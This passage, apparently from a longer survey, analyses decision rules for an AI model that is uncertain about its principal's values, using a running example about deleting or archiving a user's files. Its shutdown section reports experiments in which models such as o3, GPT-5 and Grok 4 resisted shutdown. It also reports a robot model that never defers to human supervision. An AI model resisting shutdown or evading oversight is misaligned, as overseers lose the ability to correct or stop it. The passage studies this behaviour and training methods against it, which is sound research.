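Inertia makes the same choices as maxmin in both columns because Leave is worth 0 at every credence, so an option is unanimously better than Leave exactly when its lower expectation is positive. Under complete ignorance, inertia has the assistant do nothing, while maximality permits it to delete the files even though that might make the principal worse off by 6. Both rules start from the same empty ranking, so any caution comes from the rule for choosing. An agent that may take any permitted option can swap Archive for Delete and then Delete for Leave, and end up with something worse than it started with. This is the basis of the "money pump"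 objection.

### Objectives with deliberate gaps

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have complete objectives. His examples include software that allocates doctors' time and software that assesses defendants' risk in criminal courts. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain sets of attractive conditions. The simplest of these theorems uses four conditions, which together lead in a circle:

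- Start with a population in which everyone is equally and extremely well off. Making them all better off and adding people whose lives are barely good doesn't make things worse.
- If enough people are added, a population of the same size in which everyone has the same very low but positive welfare is at least as good.
- Raising everyone's welfare a little, so that it is still very low, makes things better.
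- The population at the start can be chosen so that it is at least as good as any population with very low welfare.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the first, but the fourth implies that the first is at least as good as the last.

A ranking with gaps can avoid the contradiction by leaving some of these comparisons open, but Eckersley proves that it must leave at least two open. Suppose it follows three of the conditions and leaves only the fourth pair unranked. The three judgments form a chain whose two ends are the fourth pair, so transitivity ranks that pair too. The same argument works for a circle of any length. It doesn't determine which comparisons to leave open, so the designer still has to make a moral choice.

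Many philosophers escape the contradiction by rejecting one of the conditions. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build that decision into a system while people disagree so much about it. He also doubts that learning from human feedback would help, because a learned objective that is complete must still violate one of the conditions, and people's answers to a series of pairwise questions contain the same conflicts.

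He thinks the biggest difficulty is what the agent should do when its options are unranked. He lists six possibilities, none of which he considers ideal: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or, if the agent is very capable, do research that might settle the matter.

The file example suggests that unranked options are not equally good, because treating them as equal would make the assistant contradict its own judgment that Archive is better than Leave. Searching harder for another option looks more promising, though there may not be one. Suppose the assistant finds a spare drive on which the files would be out of the way but just as easy to reach, worth 9 under T and 1 under K. With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, this is unanimously better than all three original options. Even under complete ignorance, it is better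 than Archive and Leave, though not better than Delete, so an assistant that follows inertia would then have a reason to act.

Eckersley also considers objectives that assign a probability to one outcome being better than another. Any complete ranking breaks at least one condition in a circle of *n*. The probabilities of breaking each condition therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/*n* or more. With the four conditions above, the agent must accept at least a 25% chance of breaking some particular condition.

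He finds this version more flexible, because the agent can take the action most likely to be best if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. If *p* is 0.6, Delete has a 60% chance of being best, Leave has a 40% chance, and Archive has none because it comes second under both hypotheses. An assistant that required a lead of 10 percentage points would delete the files, even if deletion were worth −600 under K.

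Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove it, and whether it holds probably depends on the agent's decision rule. Under inertia, an agent would disempower someone only if doing so were better under every value hypothesis. Maximality protects people much less, because it permits disempowering them unless some alternative is better under every hypothesis.

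### When people have to choose anyway

The principal's ranking may have gaps, like the agent's. Benavoli and colleagues showed that a rational person can look irrational when forced to choose between incomparable options. They model the person as having two utility functions, which she combines when she has to choose, using a weight that varies slightly from choice to choice.

Suppose a principal values both tidiness and keeping everything, and the weight she puts on tidiness varies around an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses Delete over Leave whenever the weight is above 0.375, which happens about 89% of the time. Between Delete and Archive, she chooses each half the time. But she always chooses the quick archive over the ordinary one because both of her utility functions favor it, even though it is better by only 0.2.

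Benavoli and colleagues derive a formula for this pattern. It resembles the usual model of a person who makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on how much the two utility functions conflict. A learner that assumes errors of constant size would predict that this principal errs most often when the options are close in value. It would not predict that she never confuses the two archives, and it would treat the 11% of cases in which she chooses Leave over Delete as mistakes.

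This affects whether the machine defers to her. In their version of the off-switch game, a robot never gains by deferring if it has a single fixed estimate of the human's utility and believes she makes errors, because it expects her only to make its decision worse. In their 1,000 simulated games, in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that used only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Forcing a rational person to choose therefore gives such a robot a reason to avoid her supervision.

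Their remedy is to let her answer that she can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. If she is otherwise rational, then no alternative is better than deferring to her. This guarantee is limited because the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, and the human in the model keeps the status quo unless the proposal is clearly better. If the assistant proposed deleting or archiving the files, the torn principal would refuse, since each option ranks below leaving them alone under one of her utility functions. The assistant can find out what she wants by asking only if she knows herself.

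People may also decline to choose because two options seem too similar. Benavoli and colleagues treat this separately, as a person with one utility function who can't detect differences below a certain size. Slightly improving one option may not settle her choice either, so that test alone doesn't reveal incomparability. Asking her to compare the improved option with the original helps tell the two cases apart. Someone who can't detect small differences won't be able to say which is better, whereas someone who is torn will pick the improved one at once.

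### Evidence that people leave options unranked

Psychologists have long known that people's stated preferences depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments in which each option has two features. Some subjects choose directly between two options. Others see one option in full and only one feature of the other, and say what the missing feature would have to be to make the options equally good. The two methods yield systematically different preferences. The paper interprets this as a sign that people often have no clear preference between the options. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the results could also mean that people have a preference and one of the methods distorts it.

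Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl tested incompleteness more directly in a 2019 paper. Their subjects chose between bets with known odds and bets with unknown odds, and could also leave the choice to chance. Under expected utility, a subject should be willing to leave the choice to chance only when the known odds make the two bets equally good. Some subjects did so over a range of odds, as one would expect if they couldn't rank the bets. But a subject who dislikes ambiguity might do the same as a hedge, like Sir Percy's coin toss between his two bets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against simple expected utility, but weaker evidence for incomplete preferences.

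In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let subjects say that they could not rank two gambles. To encourage honest answers, they based payments on preferences estimated from those answers. About 40% of subjects reported being unable to rank some gambles, though they did so infrequently. Incompleteness was similar among subjects with precise and imprecise beliefs, and it also appeared when the odds were known, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute it more to unclear tastes than to unclear beliefs. Subjects showed more inconsistencies and reversals when they were forced to choose.

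That last result supports the main assumption behind the forced-choice argument. The finding about tastes also suggests that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set of utility functions models a torn principal better than Bewley's set of probabilities. But the subjects chose among gambles for money, where one might expect tastes to be fairly clear. People may well leave more pairs unranked when deciding what to do with ten years of photographs, and neither experiment tested that.

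### Incomplete preferences about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train artificial agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are willing to be shut down, not to reflect anyone's uncertainty about values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind the proposal. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what will happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The obvious solution is an agent with neither preference.

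*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) recommends training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers three coins to two if it will shut down at the same time either way, but it has no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late.

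Indifference would not be enough to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that was indifferent between two coins with an early shutdown and two coins with a late one would prefer the late shutdown if it came with a third coin, which would give it a reason to resist the early one. If the agent instead leaves the original two options unranked, the extra coin doesn't create a preference, just as the small storage fee didn't create one between deleting and archiving.

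To train this behavior, Thornley and his co-authors use a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. They then measure two things. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths *l*, and usefulness is how many coins *C* it collects compared with the most it could expect to collect at each length:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l),\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{E[C\mid l]}{E^{*}[C\mid l]}$$

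The starred expectation is for the best policy for that length. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each length half the time.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to larger simulated agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to a summary of the paper, the simulated agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The language models then faced an unfamiliar test in which they could give something up to influence when they would be shut down.

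| Result in the unfamiliar test | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 and 0.30 | 0.42 and 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 and 0.01 | 0.53 and 0.00 |

The first row matters more for safety than the second, which looks like near-complete success. A model that chooses at random can interfere often even if interference is never its most likely choice. After training, Qwen interfered with an average probability of 0.30. Both models are far smaller than the leading systems, and Cullen and colleagues claim only early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents.

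Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or 100 coins if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, when it could have collected 100. Its usefulness score is still perfect, because the score compares it only with other policies in runs of the same length. So a gain of 11% or 18% on that measure doesn't mean the agents collected more coins overall. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

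Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about what people want has a reason to comply. He also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that they would be shut down partway through a set of math problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad reasonably points out that these models would have done no harm by carrying on. But his argument about requests assumes an agent that cares about people's wishes, and Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training fails to produce one.

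Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by giving the agent a strict order of priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. They reject the simpler approach of adding a large fixed bonus for compliance, because an agent with enough tasks to finish could gain more by ignoring the instruction. They expect such priorities to be hard to learn from examples of human preferences, and suggest building them in.

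This design doesn't require the agent to be neutral about how long it runs, so it avoids the loss that Thorstad describes. However, the agent in the model learns the human's decision about shutdown before it acts, so the model doesn't cover an agent that stops her from giving the instruction, which Thornley's proposal is also meant to prevent.

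## Adding decisiveness to an incomplete ranking

With *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, an assistant that follows the unanimity rule can rank archiving the files above leaving them, but it can't place Delete in the ranking. Inertia and maximality are ways to choose from such a ranking without filling its gaps. Alternatively, the assistant can keep the incomplete ranking as a record of the comparisons it can defend and add a completion, a full ranking that preserves those comparisons and settles the rest. It consults the completion only when it has to choose. On this view, maxmin and alpha-maxmin complement the unanimity rule by supplying the completion.

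### Two standards of rationality

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) set a different standard for each ranking. A preference is *objectively rational* if the chooser can convince others that it is right. It is *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong. They admit that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", since the definition doesn't refer to any external truth.

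An objective preference is like a statement with a proof, which can draw on accepted facts and statistics, logic, and the axioms of decision theory. If everyone accepts that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the assistant can prove that Archive is better than Leave, but it can't prove how Delete compares with Leave. A subjective preference needs no proof, but it has to fit with the chooser's other preferences.

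The two standards support different axioms. Suppose one option is worth 1 under T and 0 under K, another is worth 0 under T and 1 under K, and the chooser has no idea which hypothesis is true. She can't defend a preference for either option. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that if she has to decide, she might "shrug her shoulders" and treat them as equal because the situation is symmetrical. Yet she could reasonably prefer a coin toss between them to either one, because the toss is worth 1/2 whichever hypothesis is true.

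Expected utility theory rules this out, because a tie between two options should remain a tie when both are mixed with any third option. Gilboa and colleagues keep that requirement for the objective ranking, where a proof that one option is better still holds after any such mixing. For the subjective ranking, they require only certainty independence, which limits the third option to a sure payoff. Given these and some standard axioms, the objective ranking follows the unanimity rule for some credence set.

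### How caution leads to maxmin

Two further conditions connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good. If a chooser violated it, her own proof that the first option is at least as good would show that her subjective ranking was wrong.

*Caution* applies when the chooser compares an uncertain option with a sure payoff, which is worth the same under every hypothesis. If she cannot prove that the uncertain option is at least as good as the sure payoff, she must judge the sure payoff to be at least as good as the uncertain option.

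Together, these conditions determine what Delete is worth, as we can see by comparing it with an imaginary option worth a fixed amount *x* under both hypotheses. If *x* is −1.2 or less, Delete is at least as good at every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, so consistency requires the assistant to rank it at least as high. If *x* is even slightly above −1.2, Delete is worse at *p* = 0.3, so the assistant has no proof in Delete's favor and caution requires it to rank the sure payoff at least as high. Delete must therefore be exactly as good as a sure payoff of −1.2, which is its lower expectation. The same argument applies to every other option, so the assistant ranks them all by their lower expectations, as maxmin does.

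Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem, this derivation of maxmin does not require a separate axiom of uncertainty aversion. A slightly stronger caution axiom ranks the sure payoff strictly above an uncertain option unless the incomplete ranking shows that the option is at least as good. Under that axiom, maxmin follows even if the complete ranking is assumed only to be transitive and continuous.

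Gilboa and colleagues consider consistency essential to their interpretation, but call caution a much more demanding assumption. Caution implies that a chooser should be embarrassed to prefer an uncertain option to a sure one unless she can prove it is better. They acknowledge the common complaint that worst-case evaluation is unreasonable and describe milder completions. Without caution, the subjective ranking can apply maxmin to a smaller credence set inside the original one. If mixing both options with any third option must also leave their ranking unchanged, the smaller set contains only one credence, and the completion is ordinary expected value. Soares's advice to use the middle of the range is therefore another way to complete the incomplete ranking that maxmin completes.

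Caution is harder to justify when an agent is unsure of values than when it is unsure of an urn's contents, because caution depends on which options count as sure. A $100 prize is the same whatever color the ball is. Leave counts as sure only because the file example scores it as 0 under both hypotheses. Adding 6 to every payoff under K doesn't change what either kind of principal wants, but it makes Archive the sure option and Leave the gamble. The theorem also relies on Bewley's assumption that the chooser can rank all sure outcomes.

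### How security and potential lead to alpha-maxmin

Frick and colleagues keep the axioms for each ranking but replace caution with a condition they call security-potential dominance. Option A is *more secure* than option B if A is objectively at least as good as every sure payoff that B is objectively at least as good as. A has *more potential* than B if every sure payoff that is objectively at least as good as A is also objectively at least as good as B. If A is more secure than B and has more potential, the axiom requires the chooser to find A at least as good as B.

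Archive is more secure than Delete, because the assistant can prove that Archive is at least as good as a sure payoff of 0.8, but can prove this for Delete only up to −1.2. Delete has more potential, because a sure payoff must reach 5.2 to be provably as good as Delete and only 3.2 to be provably as good as Archive. The axiom therefore doesn't determine how to rank the two. Preferring sure payoffs, as Caution requires, amounts to counting security alone, and Frick and colleagues show that a chooser who always prefers the more secure option follows maxmin. A chooser who always prefers the option with more potential considers only the best case.

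To see why the axiom leads to alpha-maxmin, notice that security depends only on an option's lower expectation and potential only on its upper expectation. Two options with the same range are therefore equally good. Suppose that an option with a range from 0 to 1 is exactly as good as a sure payoff of 1 − α. Any other range, from *L* to *U*, is the same range stretched by a factor of *U* − *L* and then raised by *L*. Certainty independence means that stretching and raising don't disturb any comparison, so an option with that range must be worth

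$$L+(1-\alpha)(U-L)=\alpha L+(1-\alpha)U$$

With both rankings, an observer can calculate α and the credence set, which often can't be determined from choices alone. In the objective ranking, Archive is at least as good as any sure payoff up to 0.8, and solving 6*p* − 1 = 0.8 gives 0.3 as the bottom of the credence range. The corresponding upper figure, 3.2, gives 0.7 as the top. The observer can then calculate α from one forced comparison. If the assistant treats Delete as equal to a sure payoff of 0.72, α is (5.2 − 0.72)/6.4, or 0.7. Frick and colleagues add that the observer needs only the objective comparisons among bets with two possible outcomes, unless α is exactly one half.

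These rankings also let an auditor compare the caution of two agents with different evidence. The auditor finds an option for each agent so that both options have the same range, then asks what sure payoff each agent would accept in exchange. The agent with the higher α accepts a lower payoff.

The axioms don't require α to stay the same when evidence arrives. Frick and colleagues extend security-potential dominance to choices made after receiving evidence, and the extended axiom determines the new credence set but allows any new α. They suggest that surprising news might affect a person's attitude to ambiguity differently from expected news. A designer who wants the agent's caution to stay constant has to add that as a separate condition.

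### Hope-and-prepare preferences

The combination of security and potential can also serve as an incomplete ranking in its own right. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, study rankings in which one option is at least as good as another only if its worst case and its best case are both at least as good:

$$a\succsim b \iff \underline{E}(a)\ge\underline{E}(b)\ \text{ and }\ \overline{E}(a)\ge\overline{E}(b)$$

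They call these *hope-and-prepare preferences*. The general version allows one credence set for the worst case and another for the best. In one of their examples, a basketball fan accepts experts' predictions when she fears the worst, but plays down her team's chance of a heavy defeat when she hopes for the best. An assistant has no obvious reason to do this, so the file example uses one set for both.

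Two more options illustrate the rule. *Copy* backs up the files, which is worth −0.8 under T because it adds clutter and 5.2 under K because the files are safer. *Delete duplicates* removes only the redundant files, which is worth 9.5 under T and −0.5 under K.

| Option | Payoff under T | Payoff under K | Expected value | Range, *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −6 | 16*p* − 6 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
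| Archive | 5 | −1 | 6*p* − 1 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Copy | −0.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 − 6*p* | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Delete duplicates | 9.5 | −0.5 | 10*p* − 0.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 |

Both ends of Copy's range are 0.2 higher than Archive's, so hope-and-prepare ranks Copy above Archive. It doesn't rank Delete against Archive, because Delete's best case is better than Archive's but its worst case is worse.

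The main axiom behind the rule ranks two options by comparing each with sure payoffs. Suppose one sure payoff is better than option *b* but unranked with option *a*, and another is worse than *a* but unranked with *b*. The axiom then requires that *a* be better than *b*. For Copy and Archive, 3.3 and 0.9 are two such payoffs. A sure 3.3 is better than Archive at every credence but falls inside Copy's range, so Copy has the higher upper expectation. A sure 0.9 is worse than Copy at every credence but falls inside Archive's range, so Copy also has the higher lower expectation. The unanimity rule violates this axiom. It gives the same four comparisons with sure payoffs but leaves Copy and Archive unranked because Archive is better at some credences.

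Bardier and colleagues also prove that alpha-maxmin, with the same α for every option, is the only way to complete the ranking that satisfies certainty independence and the standard conditions. If one option is at least as good as another in both the worst case and the best case, any weighted average of the two cases ranks it at least as high. So hope-and-prepare ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when alpha-maxmin does so for every α from 0 to 1. Hope-and-prepare therefore suits a designer who accepts alpha-maxmin but can't decide on a value for α, much as the unanimity rule suits one who accepts expected value but can't decide on a credence.

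### The stricter twofold rule

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, propose a much more demanding test. One option is better than another only if its worst case beats the other's best case:

$$a\succ b \iff \underline{E}(a)>\overline{E}(b)$$

This rule does not rank Delete duplicates above Archive, because Delete duplicates' lower expectation of 2.5 is less than Archive's upper expectation of 3.2. Yet Delete duplicates is better by at least 1.7 at every credence in the set. The rule can't even rank the quick archive above the ordinary one, although the quick archive is better by 0.2 under both hypotheses.

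One axiom prevents the rule from ranking options whose payoff ranges overlap. Under this axiom, if a sure payoff is unranked with each of two options, those options must be unranked with each other. For example, a sure payoff of 3 lies inside the ranges of both Delete duplicates and Archive, so the assistant can't rank it against either option and therefore can't rank the two options against each other. The same is true of any two overlapping ranges, because they have some payoff in common.

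Echenique and colleagues consider people who know roughly what an action can lead to but can't trace how the result depends on the state of the world. One of their examples is the ancient Romans, who added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about microbes. Another is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is at least as good as any other bid, whatever your rivals do. People in experiments often bid something else, which makes sense if they compare only the range of results that each bid might bring. Someone might overbid as if bidding aggressively would lead her rivals to bid less.

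The assistant in the file example has a payoff for each option under each value hypothesis, so it has no reason to discard that information. Some agents may have only separate estimates of each option's best and worst case. Such an agent can't apply the unanimity rule, because it doesn't know which hypothesis produced which estimate. Twofold comparisons are still safe, because an option whose worst case beats another's best case is better at every credence, but hope-and-prepare comparisons may not be safe.

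Echenique and colleagues show that under weak conditions every completion of the twofold ranking mixes the worst and best cases, but α may vary from one option to another. Adding caution again produces maxmin, because caution relies only on comparisons with sure payoffs, which the twofold and unanimity rules treat in the same way.

### What extra decisiveness costs

The five options form ten pairs. For each pair, the table shows which option each rule ranks higher when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. A dash means the rule leaves the pair unranked.

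| Pair | Twofold | Unanimity | Hope-and-prepare | Alpha-maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, Leave | Archive | Archive | Archive | Archive |
| Copy, Leave | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Delete duplicates, Leave | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates |
| Delete duplicates, Delete | – | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates |
| Delete duplicates, Archive | – | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates |
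| Delete duplicates, Copy | – | – | Delete duplicates | Delete duplicates |
| Copy, Archive | – | – | Copy | Copy |
| Delete, Leave | – | – | – | Delete if α is below 0.81, otherwise Leave |
| Delete, Archive | – | – | – | Delete if α is below 0.5, otherwise Archive |
| Delete, Copy | – | – | – | Delete if α is below 0.45, otherwise Copy |
| Pairs ranked | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

(At the exact thresholds, alpha-maxmin ranks the two options as equally good.)

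Each rule keeps the rankings of the rule to its left and adds more, as always happens when the rules share a credence set. The three incomplete rules agree about every pair that includes Leave, because Leave has a sure payoff, and differ only over pairs in which both options are uncertain.

Bardier and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness, and argue that a ranking can be too incomplete to be useful. Their example is the draft in which American basketball teams choose young players. Commentators often compare these players by their "ceiling" and "floor". A scout who followed the twofold or unanimity rule might rank only an exceptional player, such as Victor Wembanyama, above the rest. In a year when the players were similar, the scout might not be able to rank anyone.

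The extra rankings can also be wrong at credences the agent takes seriously. Hope-and-prepare ranks Copy above Archive, but Archive has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above about 0.52, and it leads by 2.2 at *p* = 0.7. The ranking doesn't reflect this because the rule never compares the two options at the same credence. Copy does worst at *p* = 0.7 and Archive does worst at *p* = 0.3, so the rule compares Copy at 0.7 with Archive at 0.3, and Copy at 0.3 with Archive at 0.7.

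The quick archive is worth 5.2 under T and −0.8 under K, the reverse of Copy's payoffs, and it has the same range as Copy, so hope-and-prepare ranks the two as equally good. But the quick archive is better than the ordinary archive whatever the principal wants, while Copy beats it only if she is likely enough to want everything kept.

Alpha-maxmin has the same defect. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, interprets it as a game between an optimistic self and a pessimistic self. Each picks a credence from the set, and the chooser values the option at a weighted average of the two. If the pessimist's weight is α = 0.7, then for Archive the pessimist picks 0.3 and the optimist picks 0.7, so the average is 0.42. For Copy they pick the opposite ends, and the average is 0.58. The assistant thus values Archive at 1.52 and Copy at 1.72, as if the principal were more likely to want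 a tidy disk when the assistant is evaluating Copy. If it valued both at *p* = 0.58, Archive would be worth 2.48 and Copy 1.72.

Unlike the unanimity rule, hope-and-prepare can also change its ranking when the zero point changes. After adding 6 to every payoff under K, Archive is worth 5 at every credence and Copy is worth between 2.8 and 7.6, so hope-and-prepare no longer ranks them.

A more decisive rule can still help when the assistant has to act. If the assistant may choose any option that no other option beats, the twofold rule excludes only Leave and permits the other four, the unanimity rule permits Delete duplicates and Copy, and hope-and-prepare permits only Delete duplicates. Excluding Copy looks sensible here, because it is better than Delete duplicates only if *p* is below about 0.36, and then by at most 0.9, while at *p* = 0.7 it is worse by 5.5. But hope-and-prepare doesn't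 take these differences into account, so it treats this ranking the same as the much more doubtful one between Copy and Archive.

### Whether a forced choice has any authority

A completion has to respect the unanimity ranking, but many different rules meet this requirement. Each rule in this table keeps all five comparisons that the unanimity rule makes.

| Completion | Options from best to worst |
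|---|---|
| Maxmin | Delete duplicates, Copy, Archive, Leave, Delete |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7 | Delete duplicates, Copy, Archive, Delete, Leave |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.3 | Delete duplicates, Delete, Copy, Archive, Leave |
| Expected value, *p* = 0.3 | Copy, Delete duplicates, Archive, Leave, Delete |
| Expected value, *p* = 0.6 | Delete duplicates, Delete, Archive, Copy, Leave |

Delete comes second in two of these rankings and last in two others, although the evidence about the principal is the same. Its position depends on which completion the designer chose, and the designer may also be unsure which to choose. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, studies a chooser who considers several ways of completing the same objective ranking, and finds that the chooser's attitude toward those completions affects the final result.

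For someone choosing for herself, it may be enough that nobody can prove her wrong, because she bears the risk, but this is a much weaker defense for an assistant that deletes someone else's files. Gilboa and colleagues accept that which axioms people find convincing may depend on culture or personality. They test caution by whether the chooser would be embarrassed to violate it. When an agent chooses for a principal, the principal's reaction seems to matter more than the designer's, and she may think that caution is excessive or that an α of 0.7 is reckless.

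A fixed completion does make the agent predictable, and it prevents the agent from swapping Archive for Delete and then Delete for Leave. If the principal understood the rule and agreed to it in advance, she also has less reason to complain about a particular result. But while her agreement authorizes the agent to act on the rule, it doesn't show that she prefers the option the rule picks.

The difference matters if anyone learns from the assistant's decisions. Suppose it records that Copy is better than Archive, and another system later treats the record as a judgment based on expected value. That system will infer that *p* is below 0.52, which the assistant had no evidence for. An agent with two rankings can avoid this by labeling which comparisons it can defend and which it made because it had to choose.

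Without such labels, an auditor can't reliably recover them from the choices. Bardier and colleagues show how to reconstruct the hope-and-prepare ranking behind a set of alpha-maxmin choices, but only for a given α other than one half. An assistant with α = 0.7 in complete ignorance makes choices that also fit α = 0.9 with *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. The reconstruction leaves Archive and Leave unranked if the auditor assumes the first description, but puts Archive above Leave if the auditor assumes the second.

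By the standard of Gilboa and colleagues, the two rankings that hope-and-prepare adds to unanimity count as forced choices. The assistant couldn't convince a principal who thought *p* was 0.6 that Copy is better than Archive, because at that credence Archive is better by 1. These two rankings are more robust than the other three, which depend on α, but a principal has reason to accept them only if she already accepts judging options by their extremes.

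Forced choices are therefore best treated as tie-breaks, with whatever authority the principal gave the rule beforehand. She has more reason to accept the comparisons that the assistant can defend, but those depend on the credence set. Gilboa and colleagues point out that deciding what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like choosing a significance level for a statistical test. If the principal thinks *p* could be as low as 0.1, Archive's expected value at that probability is −0.4, and the assistant can no longer prove that archiving is better than leaving the files alone.

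## When the rules end in inaction

An assistant that can't justify archiving the files over leaving them will often leave them. For example, if the credence *p* that the principal wants a tidy disk could be as low as 0.1, the assistant does nothing under both maxmin and inertia. The two rules rest on different axioms, but in the file example they lead to inaction in exactly the same cases.

### The condition for doing nothing

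The match between the two rules doesn't depend on Leave being worth 0. It holds whenever doing nothing is worth the same amount, *k*, under every value hypothesis. Inertia, with doing nothing as the status quo, lets the agent take an option *a* only if *a* is worth more than *k* at every credence in the set. Maxmin ranks *a* above doing nothing only if *a*'s lower expectation is more than *k*. These tests are equivalent, because every number in a range exceeds *k* exactly when the lowest one does:

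$$E_c(a)>k\ \text{ for every } c\in C \iff \underline{E}(a)>k$$

(The set has to include its end points, as all the sets here do.)

In the file example, *k* is 0. Archive has a positive expected value when *p* is above 1/6, and Delete does when *p* is above 3/8. So the assistant acts exactly when its lowest credence in T is above 1/6. If its credences range from 0.16 to 0.99, it does nothing. The rules can still give different answers when more than one option beats Leave. If the credences range from 0.4 to 0.6, Archive and Delete are both better than Leave at every value of *p* in the range. Inertia allows either, while maxmin picks Archive because its lowest expected value is 1.4, compared with 0.4 for Delete.

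Evidence can end the inaction, and it does so sooner when the lowest initial credence in T is higher. In the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, each folder that the principal empties roughly doubles the odds of T. If the lowest credence is 0.05, two emptied folders raise it to 0.18, and the assistant archives the files. If it is 0.01, the assistant needs to see five. Under complete ignorance the lowest credence is zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a credence of zero. An assistant that updates every credence in its set this way would therefore leave the files alone however many folders she emptied.

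An assistant using alpha-maxmin acts more readily because the highest credence also counts. It acts when α times the lowest credence plus (1 − α) times the highest is above 1/6. If *p* ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, the assistant acts for any α below about 0.89.

The rules end in inaction only if the agent has an option that is worth the same under every hypothesis. The reward-model ensembles described earlier are used to choose among answers that a model has already written, so taking the minimum score still selects an answer.

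### When doing nothing does harm

Suppose the disk is so full that new work won't save. Under hypothesis T, Leave is now worth -4 to the principal. Under hypothesis K, she would rather have the old files than the space, so Leave is still worth 0.

| Option | Payoff under T | Payoff under K | Improvement on Leave under T | Improvement on Leave under K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
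| Archive | 5 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Leave | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under complete ignorance, maxmin now selects Archive, because its worst case is −1 and Leave's is −4. Archive's best case is also better, so hope-and-prepare ranks Archive above Leave, as does alpha-maxmin at every α. Under inertia, the agent still chooses Leave, because archiving makes the principal worse off by 1 if K is true.

Inertia would keep Leave even if Leave were worth −4,000 under T, because the size of the harm matters only once the assistant has some evidence. With a loss of 4, archiving is unanimously better if the lowest credence in T is above 0.1, compared with 1/6 under the original payoffs. With a loss of 400, the threshold falls to about 0.0025. Inertia is therefore most dangerous when the agent knows almost nothing and someone is being harmed in the meantime.

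Maxmin's better answer depends on the zero point. If the designer adds 4 to every payoff under T, Leave is again worth 0 under both hypotheses. The worst cases become −6 for Delete, −1 for Archive and 0 for Leave, so maxmin goes back to leaving the files. A designer who measures every payoff relative to doing nothing makes exactly this adjustment. Maxmin therefore counts the harm from inaction only if the designer uses a different baseline.

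### What counts as doing nothing

Inaction could mean that the agent sends no command, that the world stays as it is, or that things go as they would if the principal were handling them herself. These usually coincide, but they differ in the scheduled cleanup example if the principal normally looks through old files and archives them. If the agent sends no command, the files are lost. To keep them where they are, it must cancel the cleanup. To follow the principal's usual practice, it must archive them.

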